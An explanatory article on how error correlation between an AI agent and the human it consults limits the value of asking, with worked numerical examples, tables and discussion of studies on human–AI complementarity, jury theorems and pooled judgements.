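# When an AI agent and the human it asks make the same mistakes: error correlation and the value of asking

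## What does an agent gain when it asks a human?

Error correlation between an AI agent and a human is their tendency to be wrong in the same cases. An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf, such as writing and running code, comparing suppliers or planning a trip. Many agents can stop partway and ask a person a question. Asking helps only when the agent would have been wrong and the person is right. If the person makes the same mistake, the question has taken up their time without improving the result. The number of cases where asking helps therefore depends on how often each of them is wrong and how much their errors overlap.

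### What a question costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have stopped work to wait for answers from the same person. The first has to report each day's sales and needs to know which time zone defines the day. The second is writing a checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's model, a question interrupts the person when the notification arrives and takes up their time when they answer it, and every period in which a task stays unfinished is a further loss. The person is free only now and then and answers at most one question per period, so a question that one agent could have settled by searching old records may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. But an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while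 it works. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds mental effort, slower decisions, training and monitoring to these burdens.

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, which suits their study of timing and capacity but leaves out human error. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes it. After a failure, a robot either carries out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or asks a human one question and then acts. The human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8. The robot should therefore ask when its accuracy is below the break-even point of 59%. Doubling the penalty for a question from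 3 to 6 lowers that point to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

This calculation assumes that the human is right 80% of the time on every failure, however hard it is for the robot. If the failures that are hard for the robot tend to be hard for the human too, then the human is right less than 80% of the time in the cases where the robot asks, and the calculation overstates the value of asking. The same problem applies to any query policy, meaning a rule for when an agent asks and when it acts alone.

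### Handover, approval and clarification

"Asking" covers three arrangements, and human error does different damage in each.

In a handover, the human answers in the agent's place. Machine-learning researchers study this as "learning to defer". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) treats it as routing, where a rule picks either the human's answer or the model's for each item. Because the human's answer replaces the agent's, a handover can introduce an error as well as correct one.

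In approval, the agent proposes an action and the human accepts or rejects it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or modified a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of prompts, but adds that most of those prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. A rejection stops a bad action but doesn't supply a good one. Seeing the proposal first can also pull the human's judgement towards it (anchoring).

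When an agent asks for clarification, the human says what they wanted. The questions about the time zone and the coupon are requests for clarification, which are common in practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. The human is close to being the authority on the answers to such questions. If a manager wants the business day to run on Sydney time, then Sydney time is the right answer. There is no further fact that the manager and the agent could both get wrong, so overlap in their errors matters much less.

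The agent and the human can still share mistakes when the agent asks for clarification, because some clarifications are partly about facts. A manager asked what lead time an earlier order specified may misremember it. The problem is worse when the instruction already contains the user's mistake. Suppose a manager believes that the shop's tills record sales in local time, when they record them in UTC, and tells an agent to count each day's sales from midnight to midnight in the log. The agent builds the report that way. If it asks whether midnight in the log is the start of the day, the manager says yes. The agent got the error from the person it is asking, so both are wrong on every question the misconception affects.

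### Four possible outcomes

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with a right answer that does not depend on anyone's wishes, and the agent and the human are each wrong in 100 of them. These totals aren't enough to determine how often the human can help, because we don't know how many of the errors fall on the same cases.

| | Human right | Human wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: agent right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
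| Independent errors: agent wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Overlapping errors: agent right | 846 | 54 | 900 |
| Overlapping errors: agent wrong | 54 | 46 | 100 |

In the upper half, the human is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the agent is right, so the human also gets 10 of the agent's 100 errors wrong. In the lower half, they share 46 errors. Neither is less accurate than in the upper half, but asking could help in only 54 cases instead of 90. Four quantities describe this difference.

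| Quantity | Meaning | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate, j | Share of all cases in which agent and human are both wrong | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Error correlation, phi | Correlation between "the agent is wrong" and "the human is wrong" over the same cases | 0 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate, q0 | Probability that the human is right where the agent is wrong | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| False-objection rate, r1 | Probability that the human is wrong where the agent is right | 0.10 | 0.06 |

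Write eA for the agent's error rate and eH for the human's. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in a share eA·eH of the cases. The amount by which j exceeds that product is the covariance of the two yes/no variables, which Shi and colleagues call the excess joint error. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two variables, sqrt(eA(1−eA)) and sqrt(eH(1−eH)), gives phi. Rearranged:

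j = eA·eH + phi·sqrt(eA(1−eA)·eH(1−eH))

When both error rates are 0.1 and phi is 0.4, j = 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. The other two quantities follow from j as q0 = 1 − j/eA and r1 = (eH − j)/(1 − eA). When the two error rates differ, phi cannot reach 1, because the more accurate party makes too few errors to match all of the other's. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, its maximum is about 0.67.

Shi and colleagues also express accuracy after handovers as the agent's own accuracy, plus the share of all cases that it hands over and only the human gets right, minus the share that it hands over and only the agent would have got right. An agent that hands over all 1,000 cases gains nothing in either half of the table, because the human corrects 90 errors and makes 90 new ones when errors are independent, and corrects 54 and makes 54 when phi is 0.4. Overlap starts to reduce the gain when the query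 policy picks cases better than at random. A perfect policy, which handed over exactly the agent's 100 errors, would raise accuracy from 90% to 99% with independent errors but only to 95.4% with a phi of 0.4.

A phi of 0.4 is realistic. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items that call for a safety-relevant judgement, such as whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They compared the plurality vote of a committee of three human raters with the answers of AI models, and found a phi of 0.41 between committees and models. The committees and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had similar accuracy, at 62.5% and 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the items, and only the model on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The raters were paid online, and the researchers chose tasks on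 which both humans and models make mistakes, so these figures may not carry over to an expert who answers a question about their own work.

The table assumes that the final answer is either the agent's or the human's. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish this choice from a real exchange, in which the two share information and may reach an answer that neither had at the start. A conversation can therefore correct some cases in which both were initially wrong, which no rule for choosing between their initial answers can do.

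### Independence given the truth

Interest in independent judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority votes. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and that each is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time.

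This argument depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which rarely holds. Voters who never speak to one another can still have seen the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and the encyclopedia entry treats such common causes as normal. They usually push errors in the same direction. An agent and a human who both read the same misleading log file can make the same mistake, just as two jurors can after hearing the same lying witness.

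Good judges never have independent opinions, because their opinions all tend to follow the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of two competent jurors. If the first votes "guilty", the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the second juror is more likely to vote "guilty" too. The independence that matters for asking is conditional independence given the truth. This means that, for someone who already knows the right answer, learning that one judge is wrong doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. The condition fails when something besides the truth influences both judges. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same condition to the evidence that a human and an AI system each hold, and models a human who wrongly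 assumes the condition is met.

Frequent agreement is therefore poor evidence of shared errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that two accurate observers must agree on many trials by chance alone. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong in a share p1·p2 + (1−p1)(1−p2) of the trials. For two observers at 90% accuracy, that share is 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put the agreement between two independent models of that accuracy at 81% or more, since two wrong answers may differ. In the table above, the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong rises only from 82% to 89.2%, while the number of shared errors more than quadruples. Approval rates have the same weakness. Nobody can work out the catch rate from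 the fact that users accept 97% of an agent's proposals without also knowing how many of the proposals were bad.

Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond what independence predicts, divided by the maximum possible excess. In the example, kappa is (0.892 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.4, the same as phi. The two are equal only because the error rates are equal, so published kappas can't always be used in place of phi.

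A phi of zero over a mixed set of cases differs from independence given the truth. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are harmful proposed actions and 800 are safe ones, and the agent and human each misjudge 30% of the harmful actions and 5% of the safe ones. Each still makes 100 errors. If their errors are independent within each kind, they share 18 errors on the harmful actions and 2 on the safe ones. That is 20 shared errors, compared with 10 if phi were zero, so phi over the whole set is about 0.11 and the human's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%. The extra overlap arises because harmful actions are harder for both to recognise, even though neither has influenced the other.

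### A less accurate human with different errors

The more accurate of two people may catch fewer of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent with 100 errors in 1,000 cases can choose between two people to ask. The first is the human from the lower half of the table, who errs in 10% of cases with a phi of 0.4. The second errs in 20% of cases, but independently of the agent. By the formula, the second shares only 20 errors with the agent and so catches 80 of its 100, while the first catches 54. However, the second is also wrong in 180 of the 900 cases that the agent gets right, compared with 54 for the first.

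Shi and colleagues found the first half of this pattern in their data. Their human committees were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, yet on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. In the example, the less accurate but more independent person catches 26 more errors but also raises 126 more false objections. Whether that person is more useful to an agent depends on how well the agent picks the cases it asks about and on how much harm each kind of error does.

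## When does independence matter more than accuracy?

If false objections did no harm, the agent in the last example should ask the less accurate but more independent person, who catches more of its errors. An ideal query policy would make false objections harmless by using the person's answer only when it was right. Under any real policy, the agent will act on some false objections, and the harm they do determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for independence.

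### The most that choosing between two answers can achieve

Suppose a policy can return the agent's answer or the human's, and nothing else. Where both are wrong, it returns a wrong answer whichever it picks. Both are wrong in a share j of cases, so the policy can be right in at most 1 − j of them. It reaches this ceiling if it picks the right answer whenever only one of the two is right. The agent alone is right in 1 − eA of the cases, so the most it can gain from asking is

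(1 − j) − (1 − eA) = eA − j = eA·q0

Asking can lower the agent's error rate by at most that rate multiplied by the human's catch rate. The human's error rate affects this ceiling only through j, the share of cases both get wrong. Ding and Zhang (2026) prove the same ceiling in *SpecLook* for two AI models that answer questions about images. If the human is more accurate than the agent, handing over every case is already an improvement, so Shi and colleagues measure the gain over the better of the two. That gain is at most the smaller error rate minus j.

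When agent and human have the same error rate e, the formula for j becomes e² + phi·e(1 − e). Dividing by e and subtracting from 1 gives the catch rate:

q0 = 1 − e − phi(1 − e) = (1 − e)(1 − phi)

If the agent and the human each have a 10% error rate and phi is 0.4, then q0, the share of the agent's errors that the human catches, is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Cutting both error rates to 1% with the same phi would raise q0 only to 0.594. Keeping the 10% error rates and lowering phi to 0.2 would raise it to 0.72. When both parties are rarely wrong, q0 depends almost entirely on phi.

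When the agent and the human have different error rates, the maximum possible phi is less than 1. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, divides phi by that maximum. For a human who is no more accurate than the agent, the catch rate is then the human's accuracy multiplied by one minus the adjusted phi. For example, if the agent errs in 10% of cases and the human in 25%, phi cannot exceed about 0.58, and at that value the human catches none of the agent's errors. A human as accurate as the agent, with the same phi, would catch 38% of them. Ali paired ten language models and measured how much each pair gained from pooling votes. Unadjusted phi explained at most 9% of the variation in gains on any of three benchmarks, while adjusted phi explained 67% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Catch rates or joint error rates with the agent are therefore better than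 phi for comparing several people an agent might ask.

Four datasets show how large the gain at the ceiling can be. The image data come from *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023). *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the majority vote of 48 experts with a pair of fine-tuned language models on 89 pitches in management. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has 952 items from a mixture of benchmarks, and the safety judgements come from Shi and colleagues. The catch rates, and phi in the first three rows, are calculated from the published figures.

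| Task | Human right | AI right | Phi | Catch rate | Gain at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 81.9% | 85.0% | 0.11 | 72% | 10.9 points |
| Management pitches | 41.6% | 62.9% | 0.03 | 39% | 14.6 points |
| Mixed benchmarks | 49.9% | 68.9% | 0.28 | 29% | 8.9 points |
| Safety judgements | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.41 | 37% | 12.7 points |

The experts who judged the pitches were the least accurate humans in the table, yet they caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the humans in the two rows below them, because their errors hardly correlated with the AI's. This is weak evidence by itself, because the tasks differ and the experts' contribution amounts to 13 pitches that they alone got right. Comparisons within one task are more convincing. In the image study, adding a human raised the ceiling more than adding a second model that was more accurate than the human.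 Shi and colleagues found a phi of 0.60 between their two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between humans and models. On their test items, the ceiling was 74.9% for the two models together and 78.1% to 79.1% for a model paired with the humans.

Making one partner more accurate can make it less useful if the two partners' errors become more correlated. Ding and Zhang measured a case of this with two AI models, changing only what one of them saw. In their system, a small model zooms in on part of an image before it answers, while a larger model answers from the whole image. When the larger model also received the zoomed-in crop, its error rate over 6,294 questions fell from 18.7% to 15.5%, and it answered 204 more questions correctly. But the correlation between the two models' errors (phi) rose from 0.43 to 0.54, which Ding and Zhang attribute to misleading crops that now affected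 both. At least one model was right on 26 fewer questions, a small loss of about 0.4 percentage points, and the system's final answer was correct on 33 fewer. The share of questions that at least one partner gets right falls whenever the covariance of their errors rises by more than the fall in one partner's error rate multiplied by the other's error rate.

Few systems get near the ceiling. On the mixed benchmarks, the tested rule for choosing between human and AI reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that above a certain phi, no rule based on the two answers and the confidence behind them can beat the better party. The ceiling has no such threshold, because a good enough chooser would gain something whenever each party is sometimes right where the other is wrong. A threshold could therefore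 arise only because confidence fails to show which party is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu say in a footnote that their simple formula for the threshold is exact only for parties close to guessing. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, but phi cannot exceed 1.

### Getting past the ceiling

A real exchange can beat the ceiling by producing a third answer, and Guo and colleagues exclude such discussions from their limits.

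Ali divides the effects of pooling two models' votes into four. Pooling can correct an error that only the primary model made, overturn an answer that only the primary model got right, repair an error that both made, or spoil an answer that both got right. A rule that picks one of the two models' answers can do only the first two. Pooling can repair a shared error only if the two parties give different wrong answers. Suppose that over many attempts an agent gives option A half the time and the correct option C 45% of the time, while a panel of humans splits the same way between B and C. The agent's most common answer is A and the panel's is B, but C wins when their votes are added together. This can't happen on a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer.

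Repairs of this kind are rare. Ali found that they made a negligible difference, and in Ding and Zhang's system the combined answer differed from every contributing answer on only 21 of 6,184 questions. Graded judgements can carry more information than bare verdicts, but combining opinions doesn't help much when neither party has seen the evidence that would settle the question.

New evidence can correct an error that the agent and the human share. Suppose an agent and an engineer both believe that a test failed because of a network fault. If the engineer is only asked to approve or reject the agent's plan to rerun the test, they will approve it. But if they open the server log and find a full disk, they can suggest a fix that neither had in mind. The ceiling set by shared errors doesn't limit this kind of help, though how often people give it depends on how often they look for new evidence.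 Discussion can also do harm, because two parties who were both right may talk themselves into an error.

### Asking for approval in every case

An agent that asks for approval of every action has no policy to filter out the human's mistakes, so the calculation has to include the losses they cause. Let L be the extra loss when a wrong action goes ahead instead of being stopped, K the loss when the human blocks a correct action, and c the loss from asking once. The human errs by approving a wrong action or blocking a correct one.

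An agent that acts alone loses L·eA per case on average. With approval, a wrong action goes ahead only when both parties are wrong, which costs L·j. The human blocks a correct action in a share eH − j of the cases, which costs K(eH − j), and every question costs c. The value of asking is the difference:

V = L(eA − j) − K(eH − j) − c

Economists studied a similar arrangement in the 1980s. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), a hierarchical firm accepts a project only if two reviewers approve it in turn. If each reviewer accepts a bad project with probability p, the firm accepts it with probability p², so when p is 10%, only 1% of bad projects get through. Squaring p assumes that the reviewers err independently. If their errors on bad projects had a phi of 0.4, 4.6% would get through. The same calculation applies to good projects, which a hierarchy rejects more often than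 a firm in which either reviewer can accept a project alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) weighs bad projects accepted, good projects rejected and the cost of evaluation against one another, which correspond to L, K and c respectively.

Collecting the terms in j shows what overlap does:

V = L·eA − K·eH − (L − K)·j − c

Suppose the human's total number of errors stays the same, but one error shifts from a case the agent got right to a case it got wrong. The shift lets a wrong action through, which adds a loss of L, and removes a false objection, which avoids a loss of K. Overlap therefore reduces the value of asking when L is greater than K. The reduction is large for an agent that can delete customer records, because a missed error destroys data, while a false objection means running the job again later.

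When L and K are equal, j drops out and V = L(eA − eH) − c, so only accuracy matters. Asking every time is then worthwhile only if the human is more accurate than the agent by enough to outweigh the burden of asking, c. When K is larger than L, more overlap between their mistakes increases V. Suppose an agent that monitors an elderly person proposes to call an ambulance. Blocking a call that the person needs is far worse than approving an unnecessary one, so a human who makes the same mistakes as the agent does less harm than an equally accurate human who makes different ones.

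Comparing accuracies implicitly sets L equal to K, because it counts every error the same. By that measure, a less accurate human tends to look like a burden. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list earlier studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suggest that when an AI is so much more accurate, the people may be wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, and in others too. But they also point out that a less accurate team member whose errors are independent can be valuable, because they may spot others' mistakes.

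If the human committee in Shi and colleagues' data were as good at approving Sonnet's answers as at giving its own, V would be 0.127L − 0.155K − c, based on the shares of items that only the committee or only Sonnet got right. Asking every time would then do harm if a missed error were as bad as a false objection (L = K). Even if c were zero, a missed error would have to be at least 1.22 times as bad as a false objection for asking every time to be worthwhile.

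### A worked example

If an agent and a human each err in 10% of cases, and we assume L = 100, K = 10 and c = 1 (values chosen for easy arithmetic), the value of asking is 8.1(1 − phi) − 1 per case. That is 7.10 if their errors are independent, 3.86 at a phi of 0.4 and 0.62 at a phi of 0.8. It falls to zero at a phi of about 0.88. If the human is instead right only 75% of the time but errs independently of the agent, the joint error rate is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the value of asking is 7.5 − 2.25 − 1 = 4.25. Asking this less accurate person is therefore more useful than asking someone who is right 90% of the time with a phi of 0.4 (3.86).

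This order depends on K, as the table shows.

| Human | K = 0 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, phi 0 | 8.00 | 7.10 | 6.20 | −1.00 |
| Right 90% of the time, phi 0.4 | 4.40 | 3.86 | 3.32 | −1.00 |
| Right 90% of the time, phi 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 | −1.00 |
| Right 75% of the time, phi 0 | 6.50 | 4.25 | 2.00 | −16.00 |

When K is zero, V is the gain at the ceiling multiplied by L, minus the cost of asking. As K rises, the value of asking the less accurate person falls fastest, because they wrongly block 22.5% of all cases, compared with 5.4% for the more accurate person with a phi of 0.4. The two are equally useful when K is about 12.3, which is close enough to the assumed value of 10 that a modest error in estimating K could lead an agent's designer to choose the wrong person. In the last column, where L and K are equal, asking any of the three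 people with 90% accuracy is equally useless, whatever their phi.

Another alternative to asking is to leave the agent switched off. This would lose K on each of the 90% of cases the agent would have got right, an average of 9 per case when K is 10. That is slightly less than the 10 per case lost when the agent acts alone. Asking is therefore better than leaving the agent off only if V is above 1, which requires a phi below about 0.75.

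Even with these costs, accuracy can matter more than independence. When the human's error rate is 10% and phi is 0.4, halving phi raises the value of asking from 3.86 to 5.48. Halving the error rate and leaving phi at 0.4 raises it to 5.70. The gains are similar, so a designer who could do either should choose whichever is easier.

### When the less accurate person is the better one to ask

Rewriting V with the catch rate and the false-objection rate brings in something the example held fixed, namely how often the agent is wrong:

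V = L·eA·q0 − K(1 − eA)·r1 − c

A less accurate but more independent person has a higher q0 and a higher r1. That person is the better one to ask if

L/K > [(1 − eA)/eA] × (increase in r1)/(increase in q0)

The person who is right 75% of the time raises more false objections than the more accurate person at a phi of 0.4 (r1 is 0.25 rather than 0.06), but also catches more of the agent's errors (q0 is 0.75 rather than 0.54). Because the agent is right nine times as often as it is wrong, asking the less accurate person is better only if a missed error is more than 9 × 0.19/0.21 = 8.1 times as harmful as a false objection. For the independent person in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 4.8.

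These thresholds rise steeply as the agent improves. If the agent erred in only 1% of cases and both people kept the same q0 and r1, the required ratio for the person with 75% accuracy would rise from 8.1 to about 90, because that person would have far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct actions to block by mistake. When a very accurate agent asks every time, the human's accuracy on the agent's correct actions therefore matters more, although the catch rate still depends mainly on overlap.

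Independence is also worth little without knowledge. A person who approves or rejects at random errs independently of the agent and catches half of its mistakes, but also blocks half of its correct actions. With L = 100, K = 10 and c = 1, the value of asking them is −0.5.

Phi also doesn't show which errors overlap. So far every missed error has caused the same loss, but suppose that of the agent's 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 10 cause a loss of 910 each and 90 cause a loss of 10 each, which keeps the average at 100. A human with 10% errors and a phi of 0.4 misses 46 of those 100. If the 46 include all 10 severe errors, the value of asking is −1.00. If they include none, it is 8.00, with the same accuracy and phi. Asking can therefore be worthless when the human and the agent miss the same rare, severe errors, even if phi over all cases is moderate.

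Independence matters more than accuracy for an ideal chooser, because only shared errors count. When a human approves every action, independence matters more only if missed errors do much more harm than false objections, the agent errs fairly often, and the independent person knows enough to recognise most correct actions. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, independence does not matter more. An agent that asks only in doubtful cases is wrong more often in those cases, so a smaller difference in harm can justify choosing the more independent person.

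## How much does a human add who judges from the same evidence?

An agent gains nothing by asking for approval every time if the human is no more accurate than the agent and missed errors do as much harm as false objections. This assumes that each gives only a yes-or-no verdict. If both also report how sure they are, the agent can pool the two judgements, and even an equally accurate human then adds something. How much the human adds depends on how far the two rely on the same evidence.

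### Pooling two graded judgements

Suppose that a question's answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that each judge's evidence comes down to a single number. A positive number is evidence for yes, a negative one is evidence for no, and a number further from zero means more confidence. The number follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation 1 and a mean of m if the true answer is yes, or −m if it is no. A judge who answers by the sign of the number is right with probability Φ(m), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, m is about 0.84.

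Now add a second judge of the same quality. The signal correlation, rho, is the correlation between the two judges' numbers given the true answer. The average of the two numbers still has mean m or −m, but its variance is (1 + rho)/2 instead of 1. Its mean is therefore larger relative to its spread, and the accuracy of the pair is

Φ(m·sqrt(2/(1 + rho)))

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 88.3% accuracy together when the correlation between their errors (rho) is 0, 84.3% when it is 0.4 and 81.2% when it is 0.8. When rho is 1, the second judge repeats the first and the pair stays at 80%. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100, asking the second judge is worth up to 8.3 per question at a rho of 0 and up to 1.2 at a rho of 0.8.

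Phi is calculated only from whose verdicts were wrong, so it differs from rho. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, a rho of 0.4 gives a phi of about 0.23, and a rho of 0.8 gives about 0.56. Shi and colleagues found a phi close to 0.4 between human committees and AI models. A phi of 0.4 corresponds to a rho of about 0.64, at which pooling raises accuracy from 80% to 82.4%.

At the same phi of 0.4, a chooser who always knew which judge was right would reach 89.6%. Pooling does worse because averaging the judgments of two equally good judges on a yes/no question means following the more confident one, who is sometimes wrong. Independent judges at 80% disagree in 32% of cases, and the more confident one is right in 76% of those. At a phi of 0.4, they disagree in only 19% of cases, and the more confident one is right in 62% of those. Shared evidence therefore leaves fewer disagreements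 to learn from and makes confidence a poorer guide to who is right, because judges who share most of their evidence tend to disagree only when that evidence is weak.

### When one judge is weaker

If the judges differ in quality, with means m1 and m2, the best weighted combination has an accuracy of Φ(M), where

M² = (m1² + m2² − 2·rho·m1·m2)/(1 − rho²)

The table shows what a judge who is right 80% of the time can reach with two different partners.

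| Partner | rho = 0 | rho = 0.4 | rho = 0.8 | rho = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 88.3% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 86.0% | 82.1% | 80.0% | 82.4% |

A partner who is right 75% of the time is more useful if their errors are independent of the agent's than if the two are correlated with a rho of 0.4. A partner who is right 80% of the time would need a rho of about 0.22 or less to be at least as useful as the independent one.

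The second row falls to 80% and then rises again. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derives the condition for this. More correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while rho is below the ratio of the weaker judge's strength to the stronger's, which here is 0.67/0.84, or about 0.80. At that value the best weight on the weaker judge is zero, so a human who is right three times out of four adds nothing. Above it, the best weight is negative, because the weaker judge's number contains almost the same noise as the stronger judge's but less information about the answer, so subtracting some of it removes more noise than information.

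An agent could rarely exploit this, since it would have to know rho very precisely and treat a colleague's opinion as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Overlap does more harm to an agent that weights both judges equally. With the partner at 75% accuracy, equal weights give 78.8% at a rho of 0.8 and 77.9% at 0.95, both worse than the stronger judge alone.

### People and image classifiers

Steyvers and colleagues also measured rho between humans and machines. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. A group of 145 people made almost 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each in four versions with different amounts of training on noisy images, classified the same images.

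Their statistical model gives each party a hidden score for every possible label. The true label tends to score higher than the others, and the gap is larger for a more skilled party. Rho is the correlation between the two parties' scores for the same label. To estimate the scores, the researchers had a network's probabilities for all 16 labels, but only a person's chosen label and confidence rating. They fitted the model to images with known labels to estimate each party's skill, rho and how each party expresses confidence. They then used the fitted model to infer the labels of other images.

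On the least noisy images, rho was about 0.4 between a human and a network, about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. In the yes/no model above, adding an equally accurate second network at a rho of 0.7 would raise a network's accuracy from 80% to 81.9%. A human with a rho of 0.4 could add as much while being right only about 75% of the time.

The experiment supports this within limits. Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair of one human and one network could do better than two humans even when the network was less accurate than the human, and better than two networks even when the human was the less accurate one. But a mixed pair beat both two humans and two networks only when the human and the network had similar accuracy. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes added less to a human than a second human did. The model predicts that a large enough gap in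 accuracy would cancel the advantage of a mixed pair even with a rho of 0 between human and network.

Mixed pairs were more accurate when the model used confidence as well as labels. When it used only the two parties' labels, and made no correction for errors typical of particular labels, the pairs were right on 89.5% of the least noisy images and 63.6% of the noisiest. Adding both parties' confidence raised these figures to 92.7% and 72.2%. With only the people's three-step confidence ratings added, the figures were 90.3% and 68.6%, so an agent can gain something by asking a person how sure they are.

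The networks date from 2012 to 2017 and only classified images, so their correlations with people are weak evidence about an agent that runs on a recent language model. Newer measurements cover other tasks. The condition for when correlation helps or hurts depends on the Gaussian model, but not on the age of the networks.

### A claimed limit on pooling

The Gaussian calculation does not produce the threshold above which Guo and colleagues say no pooling helps, although their model of confidence is also Gaussian. For equally good judges, sqrt(2/(1 + rho)) is greater than 1 whenever rho is below 1, so pooling them still helps. Two judges at 80% with a phi of 0.8 have a rho of about 0.96 and reach 80.2% together. For unequal judges, the gain disappears at one value of rho and returns above it. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) likewise reports that a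 combined classifier can outperform its members even when they are highly correlated.

Their formula for the accuracy of the best possible team also gives impossible results. For two independent judges at 80%, it gives about 97.7%, while the maximum under the Gaussian model is 88.3%. Even a chooser who always knew which judge was right would reach only 96%, because both judges are wrong in 4% of cases. The formula counts a share of all the better party's errors as corrected, including those that both parties make, and subtracts nothing for correct answers that pooling overturns. The impossibility theorem also has a problem. It implies that above the threshold every rule is strictly less accurate than the better party, but always following the better party gives exactly that party's accuracy.

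Guo, Wu and Yiu say that two parties who are each right 80% of the time can improve on this only if phi is below 0.8, but their formula is meant for parties whose accuracy is near chance. They also analysed 4,000 human–AI pairs from the image data of Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the same pattern would appear if gains shrank steadily towards zero as correlation rose. The threshold is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether an agent should ask, although pooling is likely to add little when correlation is very high.

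### Asking more people

An agent that gains little from one person could ask several. Their errors have a part that all of them share and a part private to each, and averaging cancels only the private parts. If every pair of judges has the same rho and each judge's error has variance 1, the average of n judges has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)·rho)/n. The average of k independent judges would have a variance of 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

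k = n/(1 + (n − 1)·rho)

This result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). As n grows, k approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it. An agent that asks four people has the equivalent of 1.9 independent judgements if rho is 0.4 between any two of the five judges. Asking more people would not raise this above 2.5. If each judge is right 80% of the time, that limit corresponds to an accuracy of 90.8%, while three equally accurate independent judges reach 92.8%. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) summarize the result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* by saying that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

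Human experts' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were that correlated, any number of such forecasters would be equivalent to at most 1.7 independent ones. This probably understates their value, because forecasts also correlate when they correctly follow the same ups and downs.

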